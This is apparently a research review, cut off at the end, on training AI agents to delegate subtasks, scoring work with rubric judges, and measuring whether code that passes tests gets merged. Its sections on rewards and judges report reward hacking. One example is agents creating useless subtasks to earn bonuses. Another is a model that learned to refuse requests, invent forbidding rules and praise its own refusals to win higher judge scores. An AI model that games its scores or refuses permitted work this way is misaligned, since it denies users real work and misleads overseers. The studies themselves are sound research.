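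Suppose the lead agent has three subagents count Lisbon's bike shops, translate the company's slogan and list Portuguese public holidays. All three succeed, but the report fails. With λ = 0.4, the lead agent still earns 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, although the subtasks were useless. It would have earned 1.0 for writing a good report alone, and 1.4 if it had also delegated one trivial subtask.

RAO subtracts the average reward that the lead agents earned in the other attempts at the same task, so whether training reinforces delegating useless subtasks depends on those attempts. If they all failed without delegating, the average is 0 and the agent becomes more likely to delegate useless subtasks, whereas an average of 1.0 makes it less likely to. The bonus is therefore most misleading on tasks the agent almost always fails, which is also where an agent that rarely delegates most needs an incentive to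 delegate.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for each successful subagent instead of one based on the average. The agent then launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate dropped sharply after 40 updates. Using the average kept training stable because extra subagents no longer earned extra reward. But an agent can still earn the full bonus with a single easy subtask.

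They used the bonus on only one of their three benchmarks. On the other two they set λ to 0, because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from. Without the bonus, the lead agent learns which subtasks are worth creating only from whether its own task succeeds (outcome feedback), while each subagent learns from whether its own subtask succeeds (subtask feedback).

### Harder tasks than the ones in training

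The clearest results come from TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game with invented items, where the agent may have to craft some of a recipe's ingredients first. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medium tasks, which need four to six levels of crafting, and tested it on easier and harder ones as well.

| Agent | Easy (2–3 levels) | Medium (4–6) | Hard (7–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
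| Single agent | 97% | 87% | 20% |
| Recursive agent | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Extra attempts didn't close this gap. The single agent solved only 48% of the hard tasks, even when it had 25 tries at each and needed only one to succeed. The recursive agent had learned a way of working that carried over to longer tasks.

However, the game leaves the agent little to decide about how to divide the work, because a recipe's ingredients are its natural subtasks. The instructions also strongly recommended delegating the crafting of intermediate items, and a lookup tool showed how many levels of crafting each item needed. An agent that follows the recipes and delegates the difficult ingredients will usually do well.

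The other benchmarks are closer to office work. Oolong-Real asks questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games that are too long for the model to read at once during training. The recursive agent scored 0.32 on average, compared with 0.20 for a single agent. The single agent mostly searched for keywords, while the recursive agent had copies of itself read the transcript in pieces. This is the benchmark on which Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus.

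DeepDive's questions take a series of web searches to answer. The recursive agent answered 20 of 50 (40%) and the single agent 12 (24%), but with so few questions, luck could explain part of the difference. On questions both agents solved, the recursive agent took about 18 times as long. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, recursion sped up early learning but made no lasting difference.

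Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether subagents learn better from their own results or from the result of the whole task. They trained four versions on medium crafting tasks for 100 updates:

| Reward for subagents | Each level of the tree counts equally | Each agent counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Their own success | 89% | 75% |
| The lead agent's reward | 79% | 61% |

Local rewards added 10 to 14 percentage points. This supports subtask feedback, but each subtask was a real part of the result, and a program could check it. A judge's grade for a pricing memo would be less reliable than a program's check.

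The difference between the columns is even larger. If a lead agent has 5 children and each of those has 5 more, the lead agent is one of 31 agents. Counting every agent equally makes training mostly about small subtasks, while counting every level equally gives a third of the weight to the lead agent, which has to deliver the whole task. In these runs, keeping that weight on the whole task mattered at least as much as grading the parts separately.

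### Writing the criteria before the work starts

A yes-or-no grade for each subtask doesn't distinguish excellent work from barely adequate work or show whether the subtask was worth doing. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to address both problems with SERA, a method that trains one model to split tasks, solve them and judge the results, with a separate reward for each skill.

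Before a subagent starts, its parent writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For the pricing memo, the parent might give a weight of 0.5 to using recent prices, 0.3 to including tax and 0.2 to covering all the main rivals. The rubric stays fixed, so the parent can't adapt it to what the subagent produces. Afterwards, another copy of the model scores the work. If the memo earns 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three criteria, its total is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65. If the subagent didn't complete the subtask at all, the total is 0.

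An untrained model may write criteria that have little to do with success. To correct this, Lyu and colleagues copy the situation at the moment of delegation and collect eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or an outside language model marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and training rewards criteria that rank the successes above the failures. The researchers don't reward the criteria whenever the whole task succeeds, because the same model writes the criteria and does the work. They worry that the criteria and the work would adapt to each other and scores would rise without the work improving.

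For each pair of a success and a failure, the penalty is

max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

where δ is the lead that the success should have. With δ = 0.2, a success that scores 0.9 and a failure that scores 0.5 bring no penalty. If they score 0.7 and 0.6, the order is right but the lead is too small, and the penalty is 0.1. If they score 0.6 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. The criteria only have to separate good from bad attempts at one subtask, so an easy subtask and a hard one don't need comparable scores.

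This teaches the parent to recognise a good pricing memo, but not to recognise whether the report needs one. That is the job of a further reward for delegation:

credit = success of the whole task × (leaves under this delegation ÷ all leaves in the tree)

A leaf is an agent that delegates no further work. If the pricing branch contains four of the tree's ten leaves and the report succeeds, the delegation receives a reward of 0.4. If the report fails, the delegation receives 0, even if the pricing work was good. The useless subtasks that received 0.4 under the earlier bonus now receive 0.

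The credit depends on how many leaves a branch contains rather than how important they are. In a tree with ten leaves, a single subagent that discovers there is no mechanic in Portugal would earn its parent only 0.1. Lyu and colleagues mention weighting leaves by importance as a possible improvement. They also intend trivial hand-offs to score close to zero, but if the lead agent writes the whole report itself and delegates one trivial errand, the errand earns full credit because that subagent is the only leaf.

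Measuring what a delegation contributed is difficult because one attempt doesn't show what would have happened without it. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how researchers train teams of agents, Zhang (2026) treats this as a basic obstacle to assigning credit. Lyu and colleagues already copy the situation at each delegation to train the criteria. They could use the same copies to compare a lead agent that delegates with one that doesn't.

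### What each addition contributed

Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a simulated kitchen where agents prepare several dishes. They reran RAO under the same limits as SERA, with at most three levels of delegation. The scores below are averages over four levels of difficulty.

| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
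| RAO, plus credit for decomposition | 68.9% | 51.3% |
| RAO, plus practice at writing criteria | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| Scores from untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores from trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Scores from trained criteria, plus credit for decomposition | 74.3% | 65.1% |

In the kitchen, replacing yes-or-no grades with scores from untrained criteria made little difference, but training the criteria added about 9 points, so the content of the criteria evidently matters more than the finer grading scale.

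Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because the same weights do both. The third row casts doubt on this. There, the model practised writing criteria but earned its rewards from outside grades, and its success in the kitchen fell by 6 points. If practice at judging directly improved the work, it should have helped there too. A simpler explanation for the gain in the kitchen is that better criteria gave the subagents better rewards. (The same practice did help with crafting, so the evidence isn't all on one side.)

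They also tried rewarding criteria that spread out the scores of different attempts. On the crafting tasks, this reduced the success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%. Spread is a poor substitute for accuracy because criteria that rank every failure above every success spread the scores just as widely as good ones.

In a more direct test of judgment, the trained model produced two versions of each piece of work and kept the one it scored higher. Its success in the kitchen rose from 65.1% to 67.5%, about the same as when a much stronger outside model, Kimi K3, chose between the versions (67.3%). Before training, the model gained nothing from choosing between its own versions. This suggests that training improved its ability to tell better work from worse, although the 2.4-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs.

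### Several cooks and one knife

Credit for decomposition made no clear difference on the crafting tasks but added nearly 5 points on the kitchen tasks when the model also used trained criteria. Lyu and colleagues attribute this difference to how much the subtasks depend on each other. In the crafting game, one subagent can make planks while another makes string without interfering, and if both succeed, their parent agent usually can too.

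In the kitchen, the agents share tools, ingredients and storage. Suppose two dishes need chopped ingredients and there is only one knife. If the lead agent gives each dish to a different subagent, one may hold the knife while the other uses up its steps waiting. The lead agent could instead have one subagent chop everything before the cooking starts. Grading each subtask separately won't necessarily teach the lead agent to prefer this division, but credit that depends on all the dishes can. Separate grades have the same kind of problem as choosing a door by how quickly it gets the robot out of the room.

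The explanation is plausible, and the gains did come on the harder kitchen tasks:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained criteria | 97.3% | 92.6% | 45.7% | 5.4% |
| Trained criteria, plus credit for decomposition | 98.2% | 85.0% | 54.3% | 22.9% |

But success on medium tasks fell by almost 8 points, and the two benchmarks differ in more than interdependence. The model trained on medium, hard and extreme kitchen tasks but only on medium crafting tasks. By the end of training, it solved about 96% of the medium crafting tasks even when it received no credit for decomposition. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the credit depends almost entirely on how the leaves are distributed, so the model learns little from it about which divisions work.

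Interdependence also can't fully explain this, because the same credit made no difference on the kitchen tasks when Lyu and colleagues added it to RAO. That version spent a quarter of its updates on decomposition, compared with a tenth in SERA, so it had less practice at the work itself. Some kitchen tasks have a shared tool, some have a locked door and some have nearly independent dishes, but the paper reports results only by difficulty. A clearer test would give the agents the same dishes twice, once with one knife to share and once with a knife each.

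The numbers are also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, and the full method's kitchen score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points overall and 7.8 on hard tasks. They report a spread even for models they didn't train, so at least part of the variation comes from repeating the test. Training the model again might change the results more. All the experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters, in two simulated worlds where a program can check the final result.

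### Training only the lead agent

Moonshot AI has trained a much larger model to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that creates subagents, gives them work and combines their answers. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as observations from the environment, like search results.

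Moonshot kept the subagents fixed partly because it is hard to divide credit between them and the orchestrator. The orchestrator can then increase its reward only by assigning better subtasks and making better use of the answers.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first bonus counters an orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself during training. But the orchestrator could earn that bonus by creating subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second bonus rewards finished subtasks. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. Suppose each bonus is worth at most 0.2 at the start. An orchestrator that assigns pointless subtasks and gets the report wrong can earn up to 0.4 early in training, but nothing by the end.

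Fading bonuses are a reasonable compromise between encouraging delegation and rewarding results. By the end of training, the orchestrator chooses the plan and is rewarded only for the result, so it owns the outcome in the modest sense described earlier.

Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's time in a way that gives it a reason to find and split the slowest subtask. When several subagents run at once, only the slowest one's steps count towards the limit. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 31. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs that run at the same time reduces the total to 16. Splitting the 10-step job instead would leave it at 31.

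The team scored 79.0% on searches that collect many separate facts, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. The score combines accuracy and completeness. The team also finished up to 4.5 times faster. Kimi says the system can run up to 100 subagents, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a limit of 300 for the later K2.6. But Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The reported gains are for the whole system, so we can't tell how much comes from the bonuses, the time limit or training only the orchestrator.

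### How well current models lead a team

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks include finding the cause of a software failure, writing a survey of several papers and filling in a table from web searches. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and it saw only part of the information. It had to choose subagents from a fixed pool of models, tell them what to do and combine their answers.

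GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. These averages combine different scoring methods, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on each of two tasks: finding the causes of software failures, and a treasure hunt in which subagents explore an unknown map.

The models in the subagent pool averaged at most 24.4 alone, but most of the orchestrators were stronger models that Gao and colleagues didn't test alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a fairer comparison because it was tested both ways. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, so orchestrating subagents seems to have helped it.

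Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten with 32.8, despite its special training. It ran more subagents at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. On the web-search tables, which resemble the searches in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. This doesn't show that the training failed, since the model had practised with different helpers and may have been able to do more of the work itself. It does suggest that what the orchestrator learned about delegating may not carry over well to a new team. (Kimi K2.5 came second on both the software failures and the treasure hunt.)

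An orchestrator appears to perform better when it knows its subagents' strengths. Gao and colleagues summarised earlier runs into notes about useful workflows, practical tricks and the strengths of each subagent, then gave the notes to the orchestrator. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys. Removing the notes on subagents' strengths lowered performance more on average than removing either of the other two kinds. The notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with its tasks.

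Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the answers. Combining got the lowest grades overall, and the weaker models had particular trouble with it, which fits the earlier experiments on long documents. The bike company's agent could likewise get competent memos on prices, demand and certification but combine them badly and recommend a launch next year.

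### How much of this is judgment?

Dividing up work and checking the pieces both help with holistic judgment, but the experiments provide only partial evidence for the four abilities. SERA comes closest on weighing, because its criteria have weights and training makes those weights better at separating good attempts from bad ones. But the weights apply within a subtask, so the lead agent can learn that recent prices matter more than complete ones in a pricing memo without learning that prices matter less than certification in the whole task.

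Letting the agent write its own subtasks also removes one obstacle to noticing unstated requirements. A recursive agent can start a subagent to look into repairs, which an agent with a fixed list of subtasks can't add. If the manager then gives the report a better grade, training will reinforce the decision to start that subagent. But none of these experiments tests whether agents learn to do this. The crafting game names the item to make, and the kitchen's final check covers only the required dishes and their ingredients.

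DeepDive gives some weak evidence about revising a plan. Only 1.6% of the agent's delegations ran in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game, because each search depended on what the last one had found. Deciding what to ask next after each answer requires flexibility, but less than dropping an approach that has stopped making sense. No one measured how often the agent abandoned a bad division of the work, or whether it did so more often after training.

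The agents also learned to match their effort to the difficulty of the task. In the crafting game, they used more levels of delegation for harder items, even exceeding the six allowed in training. But the lookup tool showed them how many levels an item needed, and their instructions suggested 8 to 10 steps for each. There has been much less research on how agents can decide when work is good enough without such guidance. In a curated collection of 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026, Zhang found methods for training agents to decide when to start helpers, whom to choose, how to communicate and how to combine results, but no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains them to decide when to stop.

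## Can the quality of a whole be scored as a list of parts?

Agents can learn to write rubrics for the subtasks they delegate. Developers also use rubrics to score whole pieces of work that have no single right answer, such as medical advice, short stories and market reports. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each task. Another language model, the judge, checks the finished work against the list, and the result becomes the training reward. This is outcome feedback, because the judge evaluates only the finished work. But like subtask feedback, it needs a way to combine verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole.

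Usually that is a weighted sum. If criterion j has weight w(j), and c(j) is 1 when the work meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = Σ w(j) × c(j) / Σ w(j)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares using a formula to combine the criteria with letting the judge decide how to combine them. In the second method, the judge reads the same criteria, each labelled with its importance, and gives the work one overall score from 1 to 10.

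### Nine criteria out of ten

Suppose the market report is scored on ten equally weighted criteria. The first nine cover matters such as current sales figures, import duties and working citations, and the tenth is whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. Report A meets the first nine but recommends a launch next year, although its own figures show that certification takes fourteen months, so it scores 0.9. Report B gives sound advice but misses three of the first nine, so it scores 0.7. The manager could use B after filling the gaps, but A would mislead her.

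| Scoring rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Weight of 9 on the recommendation | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Zero unless the recommendation is sound | 0 | 0.70 |
| One overall score | up to the judge | up to the judge |

If the recommendation has a weight of w and every other criterion has a weight of 1, B beats A whenever w is greater than 3. But a larger w makes the other criteria count for less, and at w = 9 each is worth only about 0.06. A larger weight also has no effect in GRPO if every attempt gets the recommendation wrong. It then shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out, so training still favours the bad recommendation with the best citations.

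A pass-or-fail condition stops the other nine criteria from making up for a bad recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses such a rule, setting the reward to zero if the work fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. But GRPO provides no training signal if every attempt fails. The judge's mistakes also have a larger effect. With equal weights, a wrong verdict on the recommendation changes the reward by 0.1, but with the condition it can turn a perfect score into zero.

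Both rules work only if someone knew in advance that the recommendation was decisive. A judge who gives an overall score can work that out from the report, and can also penalize it for leaving out something that wasn't on the list, such as repairs. But a single score doesn't show what went wrong, and it is only as good as the judge's holistic judgment.

### The same criteria, combined differently

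Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. When they scored answers by adding up the criteria met, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so an answer could make up for missing an essential point by including four optional ones.

Overall scoring gave the strongest results. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it did up to 31% better than training with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without criteria. The same judge model scored both the training and the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated that gain. On multiple-choice science questions, which don't have this problem, overall scoring did up to 7% better. The criteria were useful, but adding them up wasn't the best way to use them.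 Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle". The importance labels showed no benefit. In a separate test, a model scored 37.2% when it trained with them and 38.8% without.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how they combined them. They measured coverage, which is how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its question, and appropriateness, which is how well it meets separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. One of these is whether the answer states the need for emergency care clearly. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

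| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers attribute this to some criteria being easier to meet than others. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and it is much easier to produce. Before any training, they tested this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more specific item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

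Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving a judge the unchanged list and asking for one overall score recovered nearly 40%. The last row of the table adds failure clauses, which cancel a whole group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. This version recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or about 38%. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

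None of these methods restored appropriateness to its starting level. A language model, not clinicians, did the scoring. The damage also depends on the field. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no criteria preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the original model.

### What lists are good for

Lists of criteria can make judges more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models of different sizes to choose between answers that practitioners had approved and deliberately worsened versions. Having criteria helped every judge, and it helped the smallest judges most. When the researchers trained models with different judges, the trained models' HealthBench scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with criteria and from 0.220 to 0.254 without. The criteria raised the scores but made them only slightly more consistent across judges.

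A list also lets people check the judge's work and find specific errors that an overall score would hide. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models, one criterion at a time. In 53,447 cases, a training judge gave credit for a new success and all three stronger models refused it. The judges had accepted, for instance, half of a two-part requirement, or a related topic in place of the exact claim. In the market report, this might mean giving full credit for an import duty without the legal source that the criterion also required. During medical training, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

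A list still has one advantage over a pass-or-fail test, which is that it can distinguish between two reports that would both fail. This gives the agent more to learn from, but less than the length of the list suggests. *RuACT* (2026) found that about 61% of the criteria, counted across tasks and training steps, were inactive, because either every attempt met them or none did. At that rate, only about four of the market report's ten criteria would help rank the attempts.

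### What a list leaves out

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that spreading a reward over several criteria leaves fewer loopholes than combining everything into one number. That is plausible for faults that the criteria cover. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy can exploit what a list omits, even when the judge applies the list well. They had the same three strong models compare a trained medical model with the original, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

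One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Listing what a report should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

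Adding up scores for separate criteria also ignores how the criteria depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist, and replaces them with a graph of which criteria depend on which. In the market report, a profit forecast shouldn't earn much credit for correct arithmetic if it counts everyone in Portugal as a potential cargo bike buyer.

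Even criteria with equal weights may affect the total score unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge who gives graded scores can separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 for good citations and 0.05 for bad ones, but 0.6 for a sound recommendation and 0.4 for an unsound one. The judge is right about both criteria, but with equal weights, citation quality changes the reward 4.5 times as much as the soundness of the recommendation. If judges are less decisive about questions that require judgment, summed scores will tend to undervalue those questions.

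### Does a higher score mean better work?

Models can also learn to exploit overall scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models got nearly perfect scores from these judges but much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned first, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which would normally count as success.

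Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the model with the most striking scores. It had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal, and it did this consistently in those answers. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, this small model beat the benchmark's comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Adding rules to the judge's instructions to catch the trick didn't stop it from working on gpt-oss-120b.

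A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show better work, even when it comes from a stronger judge that had no part in the training. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to a judge that scored without reasoning. The judge then agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, but models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

This is also a reason for caution about other studies that rely on model judges. It matters less for the finding that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained medical models, since those models had never been trained to score well with any rubric judge. But the judges might still have been biased, for example toward short answers.

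### Changing the list during training

A model trained on a fixed list of criteria can learn to exploit it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a stronger judge grade a medical model every 20 steps on questions from outside its training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut is always rewarded. This raised the stronger judge's late-training scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the largest model lost 16.4 points after its peak instead of 21.5.

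Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so four criteria have weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of attempts, and an attempt's score is the share of comparisons it wins. This relies on the model being better at recognising good stories than at writing them. They tested this by having the model choose among its own stories, and a stronger judge preferred its choices to stories it had written in a single try.

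The trained model's fiction kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred it to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Their preference is stronger evidence of better work than a judge's score alone. On one fiction benchmark, the model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. But the fixed-rubric model also trained on absolute scores instead of comparisons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the changing criteria.

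The order of the changes seems to matter as much as the final list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training to match the policy's current mistakes. Restarting training with the finished rubric and keeping it fixed recovered only 5.0% of the gain on one health benchmark and 20.7% on another. *RARE* (2026) tests a single revision more cleanly. From each of the three starting points tested, 20 steps of training on revised criteria produced better video scripts than 20 steps on the old ones. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also revises the scoring and combining rules, because these too can stop working as the policy changes.

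As with a missing subtask, whoever revises the list does the noticing, so better reports needn't mean that the agent has better judgment.

### Learning from code that survives

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a list differently in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a critic to predict whether a coding agent's work will succeed, using about 152,000 pieces of work from real conversations with users. They knew whether a project had merged (accepted) the code for only 6% of the pieces. For 4%, they knew the code's survival, meaning the fraction of the agent's lines that remained in the merged version.

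So that the critic could also learn from pieces with no known result, a language model labelled every piece for 24 features, such as a misunderstood request, skipped tests or a user asking to undo the work. The labelling model's input did not include whether anyone had merged or kept the code. The critic learned to predict the labels and, where known, the result. It predicts success separately, so nobody has to assign weights to the labels.

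The first two columns of figures below give the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. The last two show how often the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight solved a benchmark problem, where choosing at random would give 57.9%.

| Critic trained on | Predicts merging | Predicts survival | Choice of 8, merge critic | Choice of 8, survival critic |
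|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Real results too | 0.64 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Real results and behaviour labels | 0.58 | 0.69 | 72.1% | 73.8% |

Real results improve the critic, which predicted merging and survival no better than chance without them. The value of the behaviour labels is less clear. They made predictions of merging worse, and they improved predictions of survival only when success meant that every line survived. Two other ways of using the survival figures gave 0.54 and 0.51. The labels helped much more with choosing among attempts, although one version did worse than random. The comparison lacks a critic trained on real conversations with behaviour labels but no results, so we can't tell how much the results contributed to the 73.8%.

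Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples for a coding agent. Training on them raised the share of benchmark problems the agent solved from 46.6% to 47.8%, only six more problems out of 500. The agent solved 50.4% when they instead chose examples whose code had survived in full, so the real results were a better guide than the critic's predictions.

The bike company could collect similar evidence by recording how much of each draft its manager keeps. With enough of these records, a critic might learn that she rewrites drafts that leave out repairs, even if no label mentions repairs.

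## How can judgment about whole outcomes be measured?

A test of holistic judgment has to separate judgment from ordinary competence. A manager should reject a market report with wrong sales figures, but her rejection reveals little about whether the agent that wrote it can weigh evidence. The test is informative when every part of the report is sound.

This suggests a measure called conditional acceptance, which is the share of outputs that experts accept as a whole, among those that pass every component check. Suppose an agent writes 100 market reports, and 40 pass every check of their searches, sums and citations. Experienced managers read those 40 and would act on 10 of them, so conditional acceptance is 10/40, or 25%. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

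Conditional acceptance can mislead when used to compare two agents. If a second agent passes the checks on 80 reports and the managers accept 16 of them, its conditional acceptance is only 20%, although it produced more usable reports than the first. It may have passed the checks on harder assignments that the first agent failed. A fairer comparison would use only the assignments on which both agents passed. It would also give the share of all reports that the managers accepted, which is 10% for the first agent and 16% for the second.

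A low share may also reflect missing instructions. Suppose the managers reject 18 reports for recommending sales through shops, an option the company ruled out years ago without telling the agent. They reject another 12 for not considering repairs. An agent with excellent judgment could still have made the first mistake, but a good analyst would have thought of repairs.

To separate the two cases, researchers could give human professionals the same brief. If the professionals also recommend shops but nearly always mention repairs, the brief caused the agent to recommend shops and the agent's judgment caused it to omit repairs. Adding the missing instructions and running the test again wouldn't separate the cases, because an agent told to consider repairs will do so whether or not it has judgment. The test should also let the agent ask questions, since noticing that a brief is incomplete is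 part of judgment.

### Code that passes its tests

Software suits this measure because automated tests check whether code works, while a project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge, although four of them had passed the tests.

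Conditional acceptance was therefore 0 out of 4. Four submissions are too few to establish a rate, since a true rate of 50% would produce no acceptances about 6% of the time. All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, two had other problems with code quality, and one didn't fully do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

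A program can check formatting, so a fuller set of component checks would have caught some of these faults. To that extent, the result shows that the tests were incomplete. But the agent also seems to have missed requirements that the task descriptions left out. The projects were well documented, METR thought the tasks needed no private knowledge, and a careful developer would have looked up the projects' standards.

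In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. These covered 95 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know which changes came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

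Five models attempted the 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts, about 56%, passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points lower on average, or about 21%. These figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the changes that passed the tests, a little over half the 68% rate for human changes. After adjusting for the human rate, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

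The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Breaking other code is the clearest failure to consider the whole, because the change fixes one part of the project but damages another. Complaints about style depend more on the reviewer. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so many of their rejections of human work concerned finishing touches. Even when METR counted near-acceptable changes as successes, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

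The models had one try at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

An Android programming benchmark suggests that newer models still often do much of a task without completing it. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40% of 30 tasks but got 80.9% of the way to a solution on average. If solved tasks count as 100% complete, it got about 68% of the way on the others. These figures measure only task success, because no expert decided whether to accept the work.

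### Freelance projects

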